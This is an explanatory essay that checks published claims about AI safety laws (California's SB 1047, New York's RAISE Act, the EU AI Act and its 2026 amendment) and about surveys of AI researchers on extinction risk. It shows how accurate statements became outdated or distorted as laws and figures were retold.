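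Others raised the same worry without the error. The bill did expose developers to criminal penalties, but for lying under oath. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* asks how developers could swear that their protections were appropriate when leading researchers disagree about what would be, and correctly adds that "committing perjury could lead to fines and even jail time". *Block SB 1047*, a post on From the New World, a blog hostile to the bill, quotes a state Senate committee's estimate that the wider perjury offence could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in incarceration.

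The a16z letter also wrongly implies that developers would have to certify their products' risks "even before those products are made commercially available". Under the July text, the first certification was due within 30 days after release. The mistake may be left over from an earlier version of the bill. In June, Midha (2024) wrote on a16z's website, in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, that developers would need to certify their models before training began.

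The think tank Brookings published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a review of false claims about the bill, two days before the veto. It concludes that Y Combinator's reading is "not how perjury would likely work in court", because a defendant must have known that the statement was false. The word "likely" is reasonable because no court ever applied the clause. The review also mentions a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

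Even this review drifts somewhat from the bill. It reports that after the August amendments, the attorney general could sue only once "critical harm" was imminent or had happened. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or similarly grave damage. The California Legislature's final text limited the main fine to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, but ordinary property damage or theft was enough. The attorney general could also seek an injunction without showing any harm.

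### How amendment made accurate claims false

The August amendments changed several of the provisions that people had been arguing about.

| | Text of 3 July 2024 | Text passed in late August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's yearly document | Certification of compliance under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury |
| Who receives it | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general |
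| Main fine | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| Fine-tuned models covered | Those above a computing threshold | Those above the same threshold that also cost over $10 million to fine-tune |
| State bodies | Five-member Board of Frontier Models, with the Division under it | Nine-member Board, no Division |

The claim that "developers must certify compliance under penalty of perjury" was accurate in July and false by the end of August. In Goldman's article, the startup founder Daniel Jeffries said he had read every version and complained that the perjury clause had survived them all. His complaint was correct at the time but out of date about six weeks later.

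After the veto, any sentence about what SB 1047 "requires" was also out of date, but older accounts remained online. In March 2026, Goldman's article still described the bill as heading to a final vote with the perjury clause intact. The date at the top should warn a careful reader, but it won't help someone who sees only a quoted sentence. LegiScan, a website that hosts bills, does better by including a notice on its copy of the July text that there are more recent revisions.

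Checking a claim against a later version of a bill can also be unfair to whoever made it. In its August letter, a16z wrote that the bill covered fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) "regardless of training costs". Brookings listed this among the misrepresentations. But a16z was quoting the July text, which covered fine-tuned models based on the amount of computing power, with no minimum cost. Legislators added the $10 million minimum later. However, the firm was wrong to say that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

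The jail claim persisted after legislators removed the perjury clause. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published by From the New World, welcomed the amended bill as one that no longer involved "arresting researchers for publishing open source models". But under the July text, a developer who released a dangerous model faced civil penalties, and the only new criminal risk was for lying in a certification. Legislators may drop a clause simply because it loses them votes, though a reader could easily take the deletion as an admission that the critics had been right.

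Brookings thinks legislators changed the bill partly to satisfy opposition based on misconceptions. Its clearest example is the safety standard. Critics said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that their models were safe, but the bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than practical certainty. Legislators replaced this with "reasonable care". The mistakes in the medical and legal cases left the original sources unchanged, but a bill's critics can get it rewritten, and accurate descriptions of the old wording then no longer match the bill.

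### The Frontier Model Division

Opponents complained that supporters misdescribed the bill too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, advertised one of the August changes as "Elimination of the Frontier Model Division". From the New World called this misleading, saying legislators had only renamed it the Board of Frontier Models.

The Division had been removed, not renamed the Board. Before the July text, which contains both, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed placing the Division under the Board. In August the attorney general took over receiving developers' reports, and the Government Operations Agency took over writing regulations, subject to the Board's approval.

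The complaint is still partly justified. Someone who saw only the word "elimination" might wrongly think that no state body would set the bill's thresholds any more. "The Division is gone, and another agency will write the rules" would have been fairer.

Most of these errors helped the side that made them. Investors in AI startups made the penalties sound harsher, and Wiener, the bill's author, made enforcement sound rarer. This doesn't show that anyone lied, but it makes opponents useful fact-checkers. Wiener and a16z were each more careful with the other side's claims than with their own side's. Wiener caught Y Combinator's mistake about perjury, and a16z correctly objected when he wrote that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million to train.

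### Two versions of the RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines mainly by the computing power used in training. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to change it. She signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

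The table compares the two official texts from the New York State Senate, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the amending *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers count as large | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
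| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No such ban |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Takes effect | 90th day after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

New York's new maximum fines are a tenth of the old ones. California legislators made a similar cut to SB 53, a later AI safety law, reducing the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A claim that repeats the old $10 million figure could therefore mislead readers about either state.

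The revenue threshold is easy to misreport even from the current text. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the law as covering companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies have the most duties, and only they face the million-dollar fines. But any developer that has trained a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one and report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue.

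### Old, early and wrong figures

Several accounts of the original act remain online. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* still describes the bill as awaiting the governor's signature and gives the $100 million threshold. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* tells businesses that the act bars the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. Both descriptions match the text passed in 2025 but not the current law.

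Alston & Bird, another law firm, gave 19 March 2026 as the date the act would take effect. That is exactly 90 days after Hochul signed the original version, though it looks like a mistake beside the current effective date. She signed the amendment eight days after 19 March, so the original rules seem to have formally taken effect for a short time before the amendment postponed the law to 2027.

Other writers reported the amendments as law before they were enacted. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, a report on the December signing, Andrews wrote that the "final text approved by Hochul" covered companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Fisher Phillips, in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, promised to explain "what actually became law" and gave the same threshold. The text Hochul had signed still had the $100 million threshold. Because the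 claims became accurate about three months after they appeared, someone who checks them today may not find the error.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) combined the two versions. It gave the threshold from the signed text but said the effective date "appears" to be 1 January 2027, which was only an agreed change. The hedge helps, but a reader who used both figures would be describing a law that never existed in that form.

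Some errors don't match any version:

- In July 2025, Willkie Farr & Gallagher wrote that the act would take effect on the "nineteenth day" after signing. The bill had "ninetieth".
- JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives the effective date as 1 July 2027, so a company that relied on it would start complying six months late.
- AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* has the state's financial regulator imposing fines "starting at $1 million". A million dollars is the maximum for a first violation, and the attorney general has to sue for it. The regulator's office can impose smaller penalties itself, such as $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement.

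Chip Dispatch reported the fines correctly, but on 11 November 2026 it said the RAISE Act "takes effect", seven weeks before the actual date. Only registration had opened. A week later, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) correctly gave 1 January 2027 as both the registration deadline and the date the law takes effect.

### Correcting each kind of error

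A writer can correct a plain misstatement by quoting the official text. Members of Congress wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 required firms to "adhere to" voluntary guidance, and The Nation (2024) answered by quoting the bill, which only required developers to "consider" it. Quotation can also correct "nineteenth day" and Y Combinator's claim about honest failures of foresight, although the Y Combinator correction also needs a sentence explaining what perjury means.

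Both sides could quote the perjury clause accurately and still disagree about how a prosecutor would treat an officer who had left out a remote risk. A fair account would attribute each reading to the people who hold it and mention that no court ever decided the question. It would be equally inaccurate to call a16z's worry "false" or to present it as settled law.

A correction to an outdated claim should give the date and version of the bill that the claim describes. "The RAISE Act allows fines of up to $10 million" should become "The version passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million, and the March 2026 amendment cut this to $1 million for a first violation." If the correction gives only the new figure, readers who find the old one in a law firm's briefing can't tell whether the briefing was wrong when it was written or has since become outdated.

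Writers can prevent much of this confusion when they first publish. An analysis published in the National Law Review on 2 January 2026, between the signing and the amendment, stated that the act "as literally enacted" used thresholds based on computing costs. It added that legislators had promised to replace them with a $500 million revenue test, and that it would describe the promised version.

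## Claims about the EU AI Act

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Marcelin (2026) writes in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* that the Council and the Parliament adopted it on 29 May 2026. That date is wrong, although the page comes from the European Parliament's own research service, which last updated it on 21 October.

### The adoption date

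The official records and a news report from the time give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6–7 May | Negotiators for Parliament and Council agree on a compromise |
| 2 June | Two parliamentary committees approve it |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it |
| 29 June | The Council approves it |
| 8 July | Both institutions sign it |
| 24 July | The Official Journal publishes it |
| 27 July | It enters into force |

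None of these steps took place on 29 May, and neither Parliament nor the Council had held its final vote by then. Parliament voted on 16 June, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The text that then went to the Council, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 18 June and leaves the date of the Council's decision blank. The signed version gives that date as 29 June.

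Someone most likely typed "May" instead of "June". The rest of the page is mostly sound, with the correct number for the regulation and the correct new dates for high-risk AI. No company's duties depend on the adoption date, so the error does little harm unless somebody copies it. A reader couldn't have spotted it from the page alone, but the page links to the regulation, whose fourth footnote gives both approval dates.

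Other conflicting dates for this law have reasonable explanations. The Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026) dates the May deal to 6 May, while the Council's online timeline dates it to 7 May. Both dates are defensible because the talks ended "in the early hours of 7 May", according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

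"Adopted" can also refer to more than one event. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) uses the word for Parliament's vote in June, though strictly Parliament adopted only its position that day. The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), a note written a week before the Council's vote, explains that the law itself would be adopted once the Council approved that position. EUR-Lex lists the regulation under 8 July, the date of signature. A writer could defend any of these three dates by naming the step it marks, but no step would justify 29 May.

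### Errors in the Council's summaries

The Council of the European Union published two summaries of the AI Act on the day it approved the law. One is an entry in its *Timeline*, and the other is a press release, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reposted as *Artificial Intelligence*. Both contain mistakes, even though the Council helped write the law.

| Subject | Council timeline | Council press release | Regulation |
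|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for older systems to mark AI-generated content | 3 months, to 2 December 2026 | 3 months, to 2 December 2026 | Four months, to 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for national testing programmes | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| How the Commission will limit overlapping rules | Implementing acts | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

The extra time in the first row is for a duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market got four more months, until 2 December. The European Parliament and Council give the same figure in a recital.

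The "3" probably comes from an earlier stage of the negotiations. The Commission had proposed a six-month period and Parliament wanted about three months, ending on 2 November, according to *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an update from that spring by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The negotiators settled on December, and someone seems to have updated the deadline but not the number of months.

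The mistake then spread. *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*, a summary by another law firm, Loyens & Loeff, puts "three months" in the same sentence as 2 December, as does *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*, from the policy news site Digital Watch. Lewis Silkin correctly reported the three-month proposal with its November deadline, but made the same mistake in a later article. The three are unlikely to have made the same miscount independently.

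The second row of the table helps show where the two law firms and Digital Watch got their information. The row covers the deadline for governments to open *regulatory sandboxes*, programmes in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. The Council's timeline gives the deadline the Council originally wanted, which is four months later than the correct one. The law firms and Digital Watch all give the correct date, as the press release does, so they probably relied on the Council's press material about the May deal and not on its timeline.

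"Implementing acts" in the third row should be "delegated acts", and the difference affects Parliament's power. The Commission can exempt products from parts of the AI Act if their own safety laws already contain equivalent requirements. It must do this by delegated act, which takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Parliament has no such veto over an implementing act. The Council used the correct term in its letter to Parliament in May.

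The press release also dates the Commission's proposal to 17 November 2025, while the Council's note from the week before has 19 November.

All these summaries get the most important change right, the new dates for high-risk AI. They are reasonable evidence for the main points of a new law but weaker evidence for its details, especially those that changed during negotiations.

### The present timetable

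These dates come from the AI Act as amended, mainly Article 113. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

| Date | What applies, or must be done |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty on staff AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, and rules on national authorities and most penalties |
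| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, on AI-made sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material, and the marking duty for older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

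Several deadlines for existing systems fall after 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists deadlines of August 2030 for high-risk systems meant for public authorities and the end of 2030 for AI components of certain large EU databases, such as those used at borders. Marcelin writes that the Act "will take full effect in 2028", which is fair for a one-line summary but wrong for anyone who runs those databases. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is more accurate because it refers only to the "main application milestones" by August 2028.

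A duty can also change while its start date stays the same. The AI literacy rule has applied since February 2025. Until July 2026, it required companies to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, and the article explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual. A description of the duty written in 2025 may therefore be out of date, even though the start date is still correct.

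For general-purpose models, duties began a year before enforcement. Companies have had to follow the rules for the most advanced models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A careless writer could easily turn the correct claim that "enforcement started in 2026" into a claim that companies had no duties before then.

### How the old dates survive

The European Commission's website has two pages titled *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The newer one gives the amended dates. In the older one, the Commission still expected a "full roll-out" by 2 August 2027. *Article 113, EU AI Act*, a copy of the provision on a small compliance website, also has the original wording, without the December 2027 date. It advises readers always to check official sources for the authoritative text.

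Other claims give the right date but still describe it as in the future. On the European Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the heading states that the powers "enter into application on 2 August 2026" and includes the question "What will change then?" This wording made sense before August, but a reader who finds the page now may think that enforcement has not begun.

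The old date, August 2026, is hard to correct because it is still right for much of the Act. Replacing every "August 2026" with "December 2027" would give the wrong date for the transparency duties, which already apply. "The AI Act has been delayed" is also too broad, because the amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI but left most other dates unchanged.

Some accounts of the amendment misstate the original dates. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes both groups of high-risk rules as moving from 2 August 2026. The original date for AI in regulated products was 2 August 2027, so companies covered by those rules gained twelve months, not twenty-four. FPF may have taken the error from the regulation, because recital 40 also gives August 2026 as the single "initial date", though it later refers to a difference between the initial dates.

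Raposo gets the product dates right but calls the other delay, from August 2026 to December 2027, a "seventeen-month reprieve", when it is sixteen months. She also places Annex III in the Digital Omnibus, when it belongs to the AI Act. Neither error affects her main argument, that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and leave the burdens on high-risk AI in place, because that is a judgement about policy.

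The best protection against drift is to name the version of the Act being cited. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a page about education law, lists the reference number of the consolidated text each article came from, which ends in the date 27 July 2026. The page also keeps a misprint from the Act's official heading, "already placed on the marked", which suggests that nobody retyped or tidied the text.

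### Bans that lose their conditions

In its June press release, the Council said that AI systems that "generate nude images of real people" would be banned from December. The sentence before it limits the ban to non-consensual images. Anyone who leaves out that limit will report a ban that also covers images of consenting adults and medical simulations made with the patient's agreement, neither of which the law forbids.

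The sentence also leaves out the limits on who the ban covers. A company may not sell a system meant for making such images. It also may not sell a general image generator without building in reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make them. The ban on use covers only people who set out to make the forbidden images, so someone who draws landscapes with a poorly protected generator does not violate it.

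"The EU has banned facial recognition" loses much more. Article 5 of the AI Act bans building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also bans police from using live systems to identify people at a distance in public places, with exceptions. If it is strictly necessary, police may use them to:

- search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
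- prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- find people suspected of certain serious crimes

Even then, the member state must have a national law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

The ban on live identification doesn't cover use by private companies, police searches of recorded footage or phones that check their owner's face. Other laws, particularly data protection law, may restrict these uses, and the AI Act treats remote identification as high-risk where it doesn't ban it. The amending regulation creates a code for organisations that assess whether "remote biometric identification systems" meet the Act's requirements, which would make little sense if all such systems were illegal.

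A fair short version would be "The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public, except in certain serious cases." This leaves out the need for approval and the separate ban on scraping, but most readers could learn from it whether the Act forbids the camera they have in mind.

The Act also bans emotion recognition only in part. The ban covers workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety uses. The Commission's summary list omits the exception but keeps the limit to workplaces and education, while the claim "The EU bans emotion recognition" omits both. A shop that uses the technology on customers has had to inform them since August 2026, and the heavier duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. A shop manager who believed the short claim would remove a lawful system, while one who knew only that the high-risk rules had been postponed might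 forget to put up a notice.

### The 10^25 threshold

The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do widespread harm. Their developers must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Writers often reduce the criteria for this group to a single number, saying that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, is automatically included.

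Articles 51 and 52 are less absolute. If a model's training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and a model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can then argue that, because of the model's specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not pose systemic risks. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

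"Automatically" is nearly right about the starting point, but the outcome isn't automatic because the developer can contest it. The short version is also misleading about smaller models, because the Commission can place a model in the group even if its training took fewer operations, after considering factors such as its abilities and number of users. A developer that kept its training just under 10^25 operations would avoid the presumption, but not necessarily the duties.

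"Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose systemic risk, though developers can contest this" is only a few words longer. It is still a simplification, because the formal presumption is about capabilities, but the difference is unlikely to change how any real model is classified.

The Commission itself simplifies the rule differently. On its page about enforcement powers, it says that developers must notify it when they know they are making "one of the most advanced models". This conveys the purpose well but leaves out the test that triggers the duty. A company whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train but performed worse than its rivals' might conclude that it had nothing to report.

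The 2026 regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55, so an accurate 2024 account of the threshold is still accurate. Readers can check this in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red.

### Where the Act itself is unclear

A summary can also overstate how certain the law is. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work. It does not mention biometric data, such as faces or voices, although the definition of an "emotion recognition system" in Article 3 does. The Commission reads the ban as limited to systems that use biometric data, so in its view the ban does not cover software that judges employees' moods from the wording of their emails. A lawyer could reply that the lawmakers would have written this limit into Article 5 if they had wanted it there. Someone who writes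 that the ban "does not apply to text" should therefore attribute this to the Commission.

AI in a regulated product can be high-risk under the Act if it is a "safety component". In 2026, Parliament and the Council admitted that the original definition of this term "does not provide the necessary clarity" for companies to apply it. They changed the definition and added that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. In 2025, two lawyers could have disagreed about whether the AI in a car's parking assistant or a smart lift was a safety component without either having misread the Act.

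A manufacturer that puts high-risk AI in a product does not have to hire an outside assessor if the product's own safety law lets it do the assessment itself and it has followed the relevant standards. This rule is now in Article 43 of the Act, so it is binding.

The claim that "identical units sold later are exempt" from the new rules for high-risk systems rests on a recital, which is not binding. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, apart from those meant for public authorities. Suppose a company sells one unit of a hiring system in November 2027 and a thousand identical units the following year. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, the thousand are exempt too, because the exemption depends on the date of the first unit. But the amended Article 111 refers only to systems that "have been placed on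 the market" before the deadline and does not mention later units of the same model.

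## Claims about studies in AI policy debates

In early 2023 a claim spread through talks, podcasts and newspapers that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in the summer of 2022. The group's results page, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), lists ten works that cite the survey, including a Politico article calling for a "Manhattan Project for AI Safety".

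AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

### The questions behind the claim

In one question, all respondents were asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run results for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

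AI Impacts also asked some respondents one of two questions about extinction. One was how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other was about the same outcome, but only as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A larger survey in 2023 repeated all three questions and added a version limited to the next 100 years. The table gives the results, mostly from the journal article *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and from its 2024 preprint.

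| Outcome | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad, assuming such machines exist | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 50% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
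| The same, from AI within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

"Half" could therefore come from the 48% or the 50% in the 2022 results. Neither question was about extinction alone.

### How the claim changed

Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made the claim the main argument of a popular talk. In a May 2023 fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin quotes the version on Harris's website. That version keeps the "inability to control AI" and the threshold of 10% or more, but it turns the survey's respondents into "AI researchers" and omits disempowerment. The physicist Max Tegmark also dropped the part about control in *Time*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in *The New York Times* of "over 700 top academics". Roughly that many people took any part of the survey, but only 162 answered the question about control.

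Leaving out control changes the finding, because the broader question had a median of 5%, so fewer than half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more. Respondents rated extinction from any AI-related cause as less likely than extinction from one particular cause, though it must be at least as likely. AI Impacts suggested that this was either noise or a known mental shortcut, in which a specific story seems more likely than a vague one. The 2023 results make noise a poor explanation, since a gap as large as the one between that year's means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

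Leaving out disempowerment is more serious. Disempowerment could include a future in which people survive but permanently lose all say over their own affairs, and nobody knows how much of the 5% or 10% respondents assigned to such outcomes. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, that there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the figure. She accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. AI Impacts had itself encouraged such shortening with a line in its summary *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that begins "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%".

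Academic authors changed other details. A table in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes AI Impacts' sentence about the 5% median exactly but attributes it to "738 AI experts", although only 559 had answered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", citing Wikipedia for the number and omitting that the question also covered disempowerment. The median answer to the same question was 5%, and the mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Both numbers are correct, but either one alone gives readers quite a different impression from the other.

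A short account of a study can be accurate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the full question, the median, the mean and the number of people who answered (1,321) in two sentences.

### A fact-check with its own mistake

Sundin mainly objects that the control question had a "response rate of four percent", which he gets by dividing 162 by 4,271. But AI Impacts randomly gave different respondents different questions, so his total includes people who would never have seen it. If AI Impacts had split its respondents evenly among ten questions, his method would give each question a response rate of under 2%, even though 17% of those contacted took part.

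He also overstates the claim he is checking. One of his subheadings reads "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", but the claim is about a 10% chance.

He is right about Harari's number, and he has a point that campaigners chose the question with the highest median. But 48% of the 559 people who answered the general question also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so the "about half" figure did not depend on 162 answers.

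### The 2023 survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 authors from six publication venues to take a survey, and 2,778 took part. The medians did not change from the previous survey, but on the question that everyone received, the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

Some of that fall may come from differences in who answered. In 2022, 179 respondents did not answer the general question, compared with 74 in the much larger 2023 survey. If all 179 had answered with less than 10%, the 2022 share would have been 36%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the two percentages are less comparable than they look.

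Even the original survey paper is inconsistent about the threshold. In both versions, Grace and colleagues write in one place that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or disempowerment, and elsewhere that they gave "at least" 10%. "Greater than" can't be right for the 51%, because the median answer to that question was exactly 10%, so no more than half of the respondents can have gone above it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses the wrong version, reporting that roughly 40% indicated "a >10% chance". In the same passage, it gives 2061 as the median date for AI to exceed human performance. That date comes from the 2016 survey; the median in the 2023 survey was 2047.

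News reports described the median imprecisely. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* said that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance", when 58% had given a chance of 5% or more. A Gizmodo picture caption said that "some researchers" gave at least a 10% chance of extinction through loss of control, when half of them had. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, by AI Impacts, had warned against another misreading, that a median of 5% means 5% of people expect disaster.

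A writer could accurately shorten this to "In a 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of the AI researchers who replied, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome."

### Who answered, and what the questions suggested

About 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part, and they may have been less worried than those who did. If researchers who would give 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the 47% in the table would correspond to about 31% of everyone invited.

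AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that it paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. The last point is weaker for the 2022 survey, which the famous claim came from, because only 73% finished that one. Its best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so activists cannot have produced that number by themselves. This doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think, but it makes a large bias from committed worriers unlikely.

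Scientific American interviewed critics of the 2023 survey for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. His opinions kept him out of the results, and Grace says she knows of a few other such cases.

Dietterich also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that anyone ever builds such machines, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad result if someone does, would answer 10% but put the overall risk from them at 5%. The questions specifically about extinction don't include this assumption, so the objection doesn't apply to their medians.

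Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply to the survey. She may be right, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on answers about extremely bad outcomes. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts gets funding from groups that already worry about AI risk. Grace answers that such surveys have been easy to fund and that much of the money went to paying respondents, to reduce the bias critics complain about.

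The hardest problem is that people are bad at estimating small probabilities. In a study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated AI extinction risk to be almost a million times lower after they saw examples of other unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains her results, because someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Her argument is reasonable for AI researchers, who are used to numbers, but nobody has tested those researchers with the same examples. In the Karger study, skilled forecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%.

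### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 it said the results were "coming soon", and in March 2026 the organiser of a Manifold prediction market about them was still waiting.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a different survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress, but the two results are not directly comparable because AI Impacts asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, not whether to stop.

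Individual estimates add to the confusion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers' odds of 10%, 20% or more had become a concern for lawmakers and ordinary people. Those odds are the researchers' own views and don't update the survey.

Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the broader of the two original extinction questions and got a median estimate of 10% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, including published polls of experts. If so, a writer who cites both the polls and the models' estimates is partly counting the same experts twice.

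### The 3% figure

People who think extinction gets too much attention also cite a statistic. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2024 and asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) presented this as the share who worry about existential risk at all.

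A researcher can put a 10% chance on extinction and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, perhaps because it is already happening. The 3% and the "half" are therefore compatible answers to different questions, and each side in the debate over what regulators should deal with first can cite the number it prefers.

The London team started the overstatement and also supplied the best correction to it. In its article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Anyone who copied the headline missed the team's warning further down that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future advanced AI.

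AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4%, the same percentage that Sundin gave for the control question. In the London survey, 4% is the share of invited people who took part, so the criticism is fair there. Tech Brew (2025) adds that the answers predate *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before replying. The answers were almost two years old when Intelligibberish described them in the present tense.

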